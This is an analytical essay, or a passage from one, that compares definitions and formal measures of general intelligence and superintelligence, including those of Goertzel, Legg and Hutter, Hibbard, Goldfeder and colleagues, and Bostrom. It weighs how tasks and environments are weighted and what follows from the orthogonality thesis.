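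Most of these tests use humans as the standard, even though Goertzel considers the human level arbitrary. Goertzel and colleagues call it a waypoint on the way to more generally intelligent systems, and they describe humans as "merely so-so" at achieving complex goals compared with other physically possible systems. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), Goertzel and Monroe point out that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen, and that most are better at seduction than at factoring large numbers.

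Goertzel also has a practical objection to the term "human-level AGI". Computers already multiply far faster than people, and he expects that by the time a machine matches people in every domain, it will be vastly superhuman in many of them, which would make "human-level" a poor description. He prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people in each major aspect of intelligence.

Unlike Goertzel, *A Definition of AGI* fixes the level at that of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10 percent, and counts a system as AGI only if it scores 100 percent. This is more useful to testers than anything Goertzel has proposed, but it also shows why he calls the level arbitrary. A six-year-old who moves abroad and picks up the language in the playground has general intelligence by his definition, but would fall well short of a well-educated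 adult. Still, Goertzel has no agreed example of general intelligence other than humans to measure machines against, which is presumably why his own tests involve schools.

### Open-ended intelligence

All the definitions up to 2014 assume that an intelligent system has goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, who worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, objected to this assumption and cited Goertzel's definition as one that makes it. They argued that a system with a given goal is only solving a problem that someone else has set, while general intelligence starts earlier, when a system forms the problem. They also argued that a universal goal covering all others would not help, because pursuing some of those goals would interfere with the rest.

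Weinbaum and Veitas proposed treating intelligence as a process by which agents come into being, separate themselves from their surroundings and begin to make sense of the world. They call this open-ended intelligence because nothing fixes in advance what the agent will become or want.

Goertzel took up the idea the same year in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), using it against Bostrom's arguments about risk, which he thought relied too heavily on machines with fixed goals. People's goals shift all the time, he wrote, and have only a limited influence on what they do. Children get better at reaching the goals they started with, but they also become interested in fundamentally different things. By this standard, a robot student that left university in its second year because it had discovered music might be showing more intelligence than one that stayed for the degree.

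Goertzel still found the old definition, "complex goals in complex environments", useful when he was building systems, and doubted only that it would seem relevant to his "AGI descendants 1000 years from now". In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wanted their new system to satisfy both conceptions. Weinbaum's work had persuaded Goertzel that general intelligence may have several dimensions and be "somewhat nebulous". He compares this to biology, where researchers study viruses without agreeing on an exact definition of life.

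However, open-ended intelligence does not distinguish AGI from narrow AI well. Weinbaum and Veitas see it in slime molds, fungi and beehives, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky chose the bee as an example of an animal with a single narrow skill. The concept may also exclude machines that most people would call general. Goertzel mentions a hypothetical program, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that would pursue goals extremely well if it had enough computing power. It could still be "lackluster" at maintaining itself as an individual and growing into something new. Such a program could learn any trade its owners asked it to, so it would meet the 2014 definition but might not meet the 2015 one.

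### A large collection of narrow programs

If a company connected ten million narrow programs to a switchboard that sent each request to the right one, the collection's goals and environments would be complex by Goertzel's measure, because they would contain an enormous variety of patterns. Goertzel and Monroe concede that measures of complexity depend on who defines them. The word "creative" does not exclude the collection either. If one of the programs contained the trick with the floor mats, a driver who used it could not tell that an engineer had thought of it first.

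Goertzel has some sympathy for the researchers who decided that human intelligence might be just "a grab bag of narrow tricks". As a teenager, he was impressed by a checkers program that could beat him.

One of his replies is that the parts of a general intelligence must help one another. Goertzel and Monroe call this cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck because it has too many possibilities to consider, another can usually solve the problem. The programs on the switchboard never do this. But this reply is about how a system works inside, which Pennachin and Goertzel had said the definition of intelligence should leave out. They also described "efficient intelligence", which is intelligence achieved with severely limited resources. The collection would presumably do badly on that measure, but an inefficient system can still have general intelligence.

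Goertzel gave a better reply in 2023, when he suggested replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope". A closed-scope system may do a huge number of things, but the set is fixed, and the system cannot generalize to contexts qualitatively very different from those in it. He introduced the term for the language models of the time, whose scope he thought broader than any individual person's. He argues that humanity's scope is open because many of the tasks people now describe on the internet are ones nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago. The ten million programs have a closed scope, and adding ten million more would not change that.

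This excludes the collection, but the exclusion depends on the phrase "qualitatively very different", which Goertzel leaves undefined. The larger the collection, the harder it would be to find a task that qualified. A tester could partly solve this problem by inventing the task after the engineers had finished. If the switchboard then wrote a new program for the task by itself, and could keep doing so for other unfamiliar tasks, the company would have built an AGI by Goertzel's definition, even if every program the switchboard wrote was narrow.

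## Formal measures of general intelligence

Goertzel's verbal definitions require someone to judge which goals are complex and which tasks are really new. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter tried to replace that judgement with mathematics. They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this definition into a formula that assigns a single number to any agent, from a fly to a chatbot.

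### Universal intelligence

The formula uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each turn, the agent (the system under test) sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Rewards also let the tester set a goal without explaining it, which matters if the agent does not understand language.

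An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **π** (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. (In an endless game the rewards must therefore shrink or run out.)
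- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.
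- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. An irregular string of the same length almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

Some environments need more weight than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complex formula with fourth powers fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer the simplest hypothesis to do better on average.

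They did not expect such agents to do better every time. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say yes without hesitation, and the man then shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Success in a single environment can be luck, so the formula adds up results from all of them.

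### How particular agents score

Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is so complex that it counts little toward the score, and Deep Blue earns hardly any reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter show that a crude learning program would score higher. The program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It chooses the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it would learn simple regularities in a huge number of environments. If it could also remember its previous action, it could learn to alternate between "up" and "down" where alternating is rewarded, which would raise its score further.

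Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score on their measure. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information, so they thought some learning algorithms might score almost as well.

Hutter's hypothetical program AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it. A limited version would search through all programs up to a certain length and running time before every action, which *The General Theory of General Intelligence* describes as completely infeasible in practice.

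Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. They reply that a definition does not have to be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if researchers defined AGI by a fixed list of tasks, somebody could build a system that did them all without being generally intelligent.

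For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, or starting with the shortest programs and working upwards. In the second case, the tester would have to reset the agent's memory each time, because otherwise the agent could cheat by learning the order. Legg worked on the problem again with Joel Veness of the University of Alberta. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the score "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer computations can approach it without ever reaching it.

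### Goertzel's changes

Goertzel liked the framework but wanted something closer to real minds. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he set out to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism". In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he observed that humans and practical AI systems combine some universality with some specialization to particular goals and environments. He proposed three changes to account for this, and restated them in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*.

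The first concerns the weights. He defines an agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" as

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν (nu) is the weight of an environment, and γ (gamma) is the weight of a goal g in that environment. T is a stretch of time, and τ (tau) is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging progress towards the goal and 0 otherwise. V is how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve in that time. The sum runs over all environments, goals and stretches of time. For a household robot, a kitchen could have a much larger ν than an abstract puzzle that can be described by a program of the same length. Boiling an egg would have a larger γ in the kitchen than in the bathroom, and τ would be 1 for ten minutes but 0 for one second.

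Goertzel writes that this formula captures his old definition of intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. It does so only if whoever chooses the weights gives a substantial share to complex goals and environments. Legg and Hutter give the most complex environments the least weight.

Goertzel's second change penalizes the use of resources. He combines time, memory and energy into one number, Q, and divides the agent's achievement by it. If the agent may use different amounts on different occasions, he takes the average, weighted by probability. An agent that achieved 0.9 using 100 units would score 0.009, while one that achieved 0.5 using 10 units would score 0.05.

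Legg and Hutter had already rejected penalties of this kind as "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But Goertzel and Monroe point out that with almost unlimited computing power, a very short program could be nearly as intelligent as possible. If so, most of the difficulty in building a mind comes from limited resources. Both points are good, and they are compatible if efficiency is measured separately from intelligence. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency a key goal of AI research, and Goertzel mentions treating low resource use as a separate objective to balance against the others.

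The third change matters most for the distinction between narrow AI and AGI. Goertzel measures an agent's breadth separately from how much it achieves. For each context (an environment, a goal and a stretch of time), he takes the agent's achievement per unit of resources and multiplies it by the context's weight. He divides each result by the total, so that the shares add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

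H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of one context. An agent that achieves something in only one context has a breadth of 0 bits. One whose achievement is spread equally over eight contexts has 3 bits. According to Goertzel's abstract, this allows "a rigorous distinction" between general and narrow AI.

### A specialist and a generalist

A toy example shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so Legg and Hutter's formula gives them weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.5 in all three. Both agents use the same resources.

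| Measure | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Score with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Score with equal weights of one third | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Breadth with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 | 0 bits | about 1.38 bits |
| Breadth with equal weights | 0 bits | about 1.58 bits |

The specialist wins with the first set of weights because its one environment carries more than half the total weight. It loses with the second set, although neither agent has changed. If it had mastered the most complex environment instead, roughly as Deep Blue did, it would have scored only 0.125.

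The generalist scores higher on breadth both times, but its score still depends on the weights. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the generalist's breadth would fall to about 0.16 bits, making it nearly as narrow as the specialist by this measure. The choice of weights therefore determines both which agent is more intelligent and how general each one is.

Because breadth is calculated as entropy, it measures only how evenly an agent performs across environments. With equal weights, an agent that scored 0.1 in all three environments would have the maximum breadth of 1.58 bits. One that scored 1, 1 and 0.1 would have only about 1.23 bits, although it did at least as well in every environment. Goertzel intended breadth to be largely independent of ability, so the formula is not mistaken, but the figure is of little use without a measure of performance next to it.

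Breadth also depends on how finely a tester divides the contexts. Strictly speaking, the opponent in a chess match is part of the environment, so a tester could count eight opponents as eight equally weighted environments. A chess program that beat all of them equally efficiently would then have a breadth of 3 bits, twice that of the generalist. The distinction is rigorous only once someone has listed the contexts, which raises the old question of where one task ends and another begins.

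### The reference machine and the choice of weights

Legg and Hutter included objectivity among the virtues of their measure, and its weights appear to avoid this problem because they come from the mathematics of computation rather than from anybody's list. But the weights still depend on the choice of a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Switching to another machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, since a program of fixed length can make one machine imitate the other. A difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

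Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that without such a restriction, one can choose a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces any given environment and all other environments need long programs. The given environment then has a weight of one half, and the combined weight of the others can be made arbitrarily small. If that environment were a chess match, universal intelligence would mostly measure chess skill, and Deep Blue would score very highly.

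Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved an even more damaging result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They used machines that give great weight to environments that behave normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but give no reward after the first deviation. By choosing the machine, they could push AIXI's score as close as they liked to the minimum, and the score of any computable policy as close as they liked to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

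No sensible tester would pick one of these contrived machines, but a tester still needs a reason to pick another. Nobody has found a convincing way to identify the most natural machine, and Leike and Hutter wrote that "no answer is in sight".

Some critics object to favouring simple environments, whichever machine is used to measure simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Hibbard compares environments to exam questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so they arguably deserve more marks, but the marks must eventually shrink towards zero because there are infinitely many questions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects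 the appeal to Occam's razor.

Giving all environments equal weight does not solve the problem. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state. He proved that every agent gets the same score if all such environments of the same size have equal weight. Among all possible environments, for each one in which a pattern continues there is another in which it breaks, so an agent can learn nothing from experience. (Equal weights worked in the toy example because it had only three environments, and the agents' scores in them were given.) A useful measure has to favour environments in which past events help an agent predict future ones.

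Hibbard therefore proposed environments written in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and maximum length and numerical operations that make them resemble the physical world. The idea is similar to Goertzel's weights. Both proposals give up universality, and with it I.Q.-style comparisons between a human and an alien from a very different universe. That loss seems acceptable. An agent would be general relative to a stated collection of environments, and critics could then argue about what belongs in it.

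### The objection that no intelligence is general

Hibbard's result is a version of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem states that all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use it in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* to argue that the idea of AGI is flawed. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, had already quarrelled in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether general intelligence exists (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*).

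Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people think of human intelligence as general only because they judge it by the tasks that humans can do. They say that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by any standard except the human one. Computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Some animals also navigate by echoes better than humans can. Humans find walking easy and chess hard because their ancestors' survival depended on walking.

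The Carlsen example is about performance, which is separate from generality. A person who is bad at chess, cooking, carpentry and French compared with some ideal machine can still do all four. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument about learning. They accept that humans adapt superbly to the kinds of task they evolved for, but deny that humans can adapt well to most others.

They also argue that general intelligence is impossible, because an agent that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, so they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". But an agent does not have to reserve energy for every possible task. A person learns trades as they come up and uses the same brain for all of them. The No Free Lunch theorem does not prove their claim either, since it gives all problems equal weight and Legg and Hutter do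 not. No agent can reach the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, but the crude learning program still ranks above Deep Blue on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly about what engineers should build. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry would predict protein structures as well as a specialised one. They make an exception for systems that send each task to a specialised part. Goertzel's definition allows such systems because it concerns what a system can do, not how it is organised.

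Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems. They are right that the idealised brain proves little, since a home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable, given unlimited memory, enough time and the right program. Hassabis made a better argument when, according to the investment platform Webull, he granted that no real system can avoid some specialization but noted that people who had evolved to hunt and gather went on to invent chess, science and modern engineering.

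The founders of the AGI field had conceded much of this long before. Goertzel accepted that generality comes in degrees and is never total, and he cited his 2010 measure as a way to separate a system's generality from its intelligence. In an article by Johnson for the University of California, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen similarly calls it a misconception that an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, since no individual human can.

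If generality is a matter of degree, the vast number of tasks that humans cannot do matters much less. Under the breadth measure, for example, contexts in which an agent achieves nothing do not affect its entropy. An agent that was equally good in a thousand equally weighted contexts and achieved nothing elsewhere would have a breadth of about 10 bits, and one that was good in a single context would have 0, however many other contexts there were. The range of tasks humans can do may be tiny compared with everything computable, but it is still far wider than a bee's. This reply cannot establish the point on the scale at which a system becomes an AGI, so somebody has to choose that as well.

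### Adaptation as an alternative goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They consider the AI researcher François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills the closest to their own, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to his human benchmarks.

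Speed of learning is sensible to measure, since a tester can time how long a system takes to master a newly invented task. Legg and Hutter's formula already partly reflects learning speed, because an agent that learns quickly starts collecting rewards sooner.

The proposal still involves generality, because a system that could learn to outdo humans at every human task would need an enormous range, and most people would call it an AGI. Its emphasis on learning is not new, since *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defined general intelligence as the skills needed to acquire a wide range of specific knowledge, or "the ability to learn anything".

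Measuring how fast a system learns still requires weighting the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones, but leave others to define utility. Even among useful tasks, the ranking of systems can depend on how much each task counts. If one system learned a new board game in an hour and a new language in a year, while another took a month for each, a tester would have to decide how much each task matters before calling either one the faster learner.

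## Bostrom's definitions of general intelligence and superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring that a machine beat people at every task. Such a machine would score higher than people however a tester weighted the tasks, so Bostrom avoids much of the trouble that Legg, Hutter and Goertzel had with weights. He measures performance across many fields and says little about what intelligence is. In *Machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence objects that Bostrom never defines it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this neglect the biggest problem with his argument.

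The complaint is only partly fair. Spectators need no theory of athletic ability to see that someone who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best athlete there. But that judgment depends on which events are included, and Bostrom's choice of which abilities to compare changed over the years.

### "Practically every field"

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far "smarter" than even the most gifted people in "practically every field". Among the fields he named were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious. One of his examples in *FAQ*, a mailing-list message from August 1998, was a human brain with extra circuitry. A person enhanced in this way would be a superintelligence but not an AGI. That possibility matters to the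 movement because, according to *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves.

In another paper from 2003, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence "outperforms" the best human brains. This improves on "smarter", which is just another way to say "more intelligent". He explained that Deep Blue doesn't meet the definition because it is "only smart within one narrow domain" and is not vastly better than the best humans even there. Today's chess programs are far stronger, but they still don't meet it because they only play chess.

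His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, contains two more versions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the earlier one, which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Thirty pages later, a superintelligence has to greatly outperform the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) notes in a Gresham College lecture that Bostrom concedes this is vague.

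These definitions differ on whether a machine that is superhuman at everything except social skill is a superintelligence. It is not one under Bostrom's 1998 and 2003 definitions, which list social skills by name. It clearly is one under the "many domains" version. Under the "virtually all" version, the answer depends on how finely someone divides the domains. The machine qualifies if social skill is one domain among a hundred, but it might not if negotiating, teaching, managing, comforting and flirting all count separately.

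The "many domains" version seems the most sensible, because even a very capable machine would probably neglect something. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, makes this point using Bostrom's own assumptions. A machine that was improving itself would learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering helps with many more goals. It would be odd to deny that such a machine was a superintelligence because it had never learned to paint. It would be less likely to lack social skills, since persuading people also helps with most goals.

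Bostrom allows for superintelligence in a single field, such as an "engineering superintelligence", but he always states the restriction. When he uses "superintelligence" without a restriction, he means a system with superhuman general intelligence.

Bostrom is less explicit about general intelligence than about superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky wrote that existing AI lacked generality, and they cited Goertzel and Pennachin's collection for "AGI", which they described as the emerging term for "real" AI. Their example of the bee and the beaver illustrates generality but does not specify how general a machine must be. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom comes closer to a standard when he writes of machines with enough general intelligence "to substitute for humans across the board". Gubrud's 1997 definition similarly depended on whether a machine could replace human brains at work.

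### Human-level machine intelligence

Bostrom needed a more exact definition when he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed experts about the future of AI. They asked when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Bostrom calls this human-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The combined median estimate was a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2040.

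The definition refers to jobs, which people already know how to evaluate, but it is unclear who the "typical human" is. Most people would be terrible surgeons, so taken literally, the definition would let an equally bad machine meet the standard for surgery. The experts presumably took the phrase to mean a typical surgeon in that case. On that reading, no human has human-level intelligence, because nobody can do most professions as well as the people who practise them.

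"Most" is also ambiguous, because half of the job titles in a country may cover far more or far less than half of its workers. The definition also includes physical work, unlike the general column in the grid of Morris and colleagues. It counts the work of dentists, plumbers and nurses, so a program without a body would have to do nearly all the office jobs to meet it.

Even Müller described the survey's standard loosely. In his 2014 journal editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, he wrote that the experts thought "high-level machine intelligence" more likely than not by 2050, and he defined the term as intelligence that surpasses human ability in nearly all respects. That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and much more demanding than the survey's. A machine that matched the typical accountant, driver and translator would meet the survey's definition even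 if it did not surpass human ability.

The survey treated superintelligence as a stage after HLMI. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Bostrom expected a faster transition, for reasons related to the intelligence explosion.

Bostrom and Müller's definition of HLMI does not require the ability to learn, though they probably assumed that the machine could retrain as human workers do. A collection of separate programs, one for each existing job, would meet the definition until enough professions had changed.

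### A faster mind and a better one

*The Transhumanist FAQ* distinguishes weak from strong superintelligence. Neither term is related to Searle's or Kurzweil's "strong AI". Weak superintelligence is a human intellect running at a higher speed, for example after uploading, in which the structure of a brain is copied into a computer. Strong superintelligence is also qualitatively smarter. Bostrom writes that speeding up a dog's brain would never produce the equivalent of a human intellect, and that there may similarly be kinds of smartness that even very fast human brains could not reach.

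He adds that the distinction may not be clear-cut. A human who lived long enough, never made a mistake and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything a computer can. This includes every step of a superintelligent program, if such programs are possible. A dog could not, because it cannot follow written instructions.

The argument proves less than it seems to. Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, the human would only be following rules. Someone would still have to supply the superintelligent program, and an ordinary person might never discover it just by thinking faster. The process would also take absurdly long. The FAQ's lowest estimate of the brain's processing power is 10^14 instructions per second, so at one instruction per second on paper, reproducing one second of human thought would take about three million years.

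In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the two kinds with speed, collective and quality superintelligence. He also redefined "strong superintelligence" as intelligence far greater than that of all present-day humans combined. A mind qualitatively better than any one person would be strong in the 2003 sense but could still fall well short of the new definition.

**Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can, but "much faster", by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom calculates that an upload running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Wilks objects that speed is not enough, because very fast calculators have existed for decades. But the definition also requires all the abilities of a human intellect, which calculators lack.

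It is harder to say whether a fast copy of an average human would be a superintelligence. At 10,000 times normal speed, a one-second pause in a conversation would give the copy almost three hours to think of a reply. In a week, it could practise chess or study law for what felt like centuries. This would make it superhuman at many things, including some social skills. But most people would not become great mathematicians however long they studied, and *Superintelligence* requires a system to greatly outperform the best human minds. The copy might therefore be a speed superintelligence but not a superintelligence, which Bostrom cannot have intended.

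Bostrom could avoid this problem by requiring the copy to do whatever any human can do, so that only a fast copy of a whole range of experts would qualify. Alternatively, he could insist that enough extra time makes up for a lack of talent. The dog example suggests that this is false when two minds differ greatly, but nobody knows whether extra time could make up for the difference between an average person and Isaac Newton.

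**Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in a wide range of fields. Bostrom had changed his mind about what can count as a superintelligence. In 1998 he excluded companies and the scientific community because they "are not intellects" and are worse than a single person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He repeated the exclusion in 2003, explaining that the members of such groups were not integrated enough.

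By 2014, Bostrom counted even a loosely connected group as a superintelligence if it was large enough. His example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a genius like Newton is born once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time. Bostrom counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence, although nobody could have a real-time conversation with it.

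A company staffed entirely by 10,000 human-level AIs, each doing its job about as well as a typical employee, would resemble a large ordinary company that never closed. The 1998 definition would not count it as a superintelligence because it is a company, while the 2014 definition would exclude it only because it is too small. Bostrom thinks that even a 50 percent increase in the world's population would be far from enough, so to qualify, the company would need vastly more AIs, much faster ones or a much better way of organising them.

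Unlike human colleagues, the AIs could share what they knew directly instead of writing reports. A customer might then be able to talk to any one of them and get an answer that drew on the work of all the others. The objection about conversation would no longer apply, and the company might qualify as an intellect even by Bostrom's 1998 definition. Bostrom allows for something like this when he writes that a sufficiently integrated collective could become a single mind, and eventually a quality superintelligence.

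**Quality superintelligence** thinks no more slowly than a person does and is "vastly qualitatively smarter". No example exists, so Bostrom explains it by analogy. Its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but whose minds otherwise work normally. They lack a specific talent that most people have, which suggests there may be talents that all humans lack. A mind with such a talent might easily solve some problems that no number of ordinary people could solve by dividing up the work. Bostrom doubts, for instance, that an office full of hack writers could produce a novel to match Proust's.

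Bostrom admits that this is the vaguest of the three definitions, and a tester could hardly apply it directly. But the three kinds of superintelligence may not stay separate for long, because he thinks any one of them could develop the technology to create the others.

### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom defines general intelligence and superintelligence by how well a system performs, not by its goals. In *Superintelligence* he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He then argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, had already appeared in 2003.

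In the same paper, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could surpass humans at moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. This is consistent with his paperclip example, because a system can know what is right without caring about it. The paperclip maker could reason about ethics better than human philosophers and still pursue only paperclips.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence also would not decide to adopt a better goal. An agent that wants X will judge any change to itself by whether it leads to more X, and becoming an agent that wants Y usually leads to less X. A superintelligence that started out friendly would try to stay friendly for the same reason. Bostrom limits the argument to machines with a clearly defined top goal, and he doubts that humans have one. Goertzel objects that people's goals shift all the time. This does not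 answer Bostrom's limited argument, but it is a good reason to ask whether advanced machines would have such a top goal.

Others deny that reason and morality can be separated so easily. According to Müller's editorial, the computer scientist András Kornai argues that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy will necessarily come to understand what is moral. Even if he is right, he must still show that the agent will act on that understanding. Müller also asks whether anything that cannot feel pleasure or pain can really have goals, and he thinks a superintelligence might conceivably have none.

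The thesis is plausible partly because Bostrom changed his definitions. In 1998 and 2003, he required a superintelligence to outdo the best humans in "general wisdom". In 2014 he described wisdom as getting the important things approximately right, and wrote that a collective superintelligence could lack it. He imagined an organisation that could run most businesses and invent most technologies, but that neglected the risk of its own destruction and collapsed after a short period of explosive growth. Such an organisation could count as superintelligent under the 2014 definition, but it would not be wise enough to meet the earlier ones.

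If wisdom includes choosing worthwhile goals, a paperclip maker is not generally wise and may not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's 1998 definition. The machine would be just as possible, and just as capable of filling the world with paperclips, under another name. Bostrom's 2014 definition, which leaves out wisdom, is therefore better for assessing what a machine could do.

### Can machines and people be ranked on one scale?

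In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the best AI systems of 2014 are "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He describes a later machine that reaches that baseline, a still later one that matches all of humanity combined, and successors that go far beyond that.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject the picture because it assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Like the critics of Legg and Hutter's formula, they point out that equally plausible ways of weighting tasks would give very different scores. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman at some things and worse than an ordinary person at others, without at any stage resembling a human overall.

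Müller, Bostrom's partner in the survey, agrees about the scale. He writes that intelligence is "surely not a simple property with a one-dimensional metric".

The objection seriously weakens the idea of a human baseline. If a machine is far better than people at law and far worse at repairing a sink, whether it has reached the baseline depends on how much weight each skill gets. The problem is less serious for HLMI, because Bostrom and Müller only asked how many professions the machine can do, although this in effect gives every profession the same weight.

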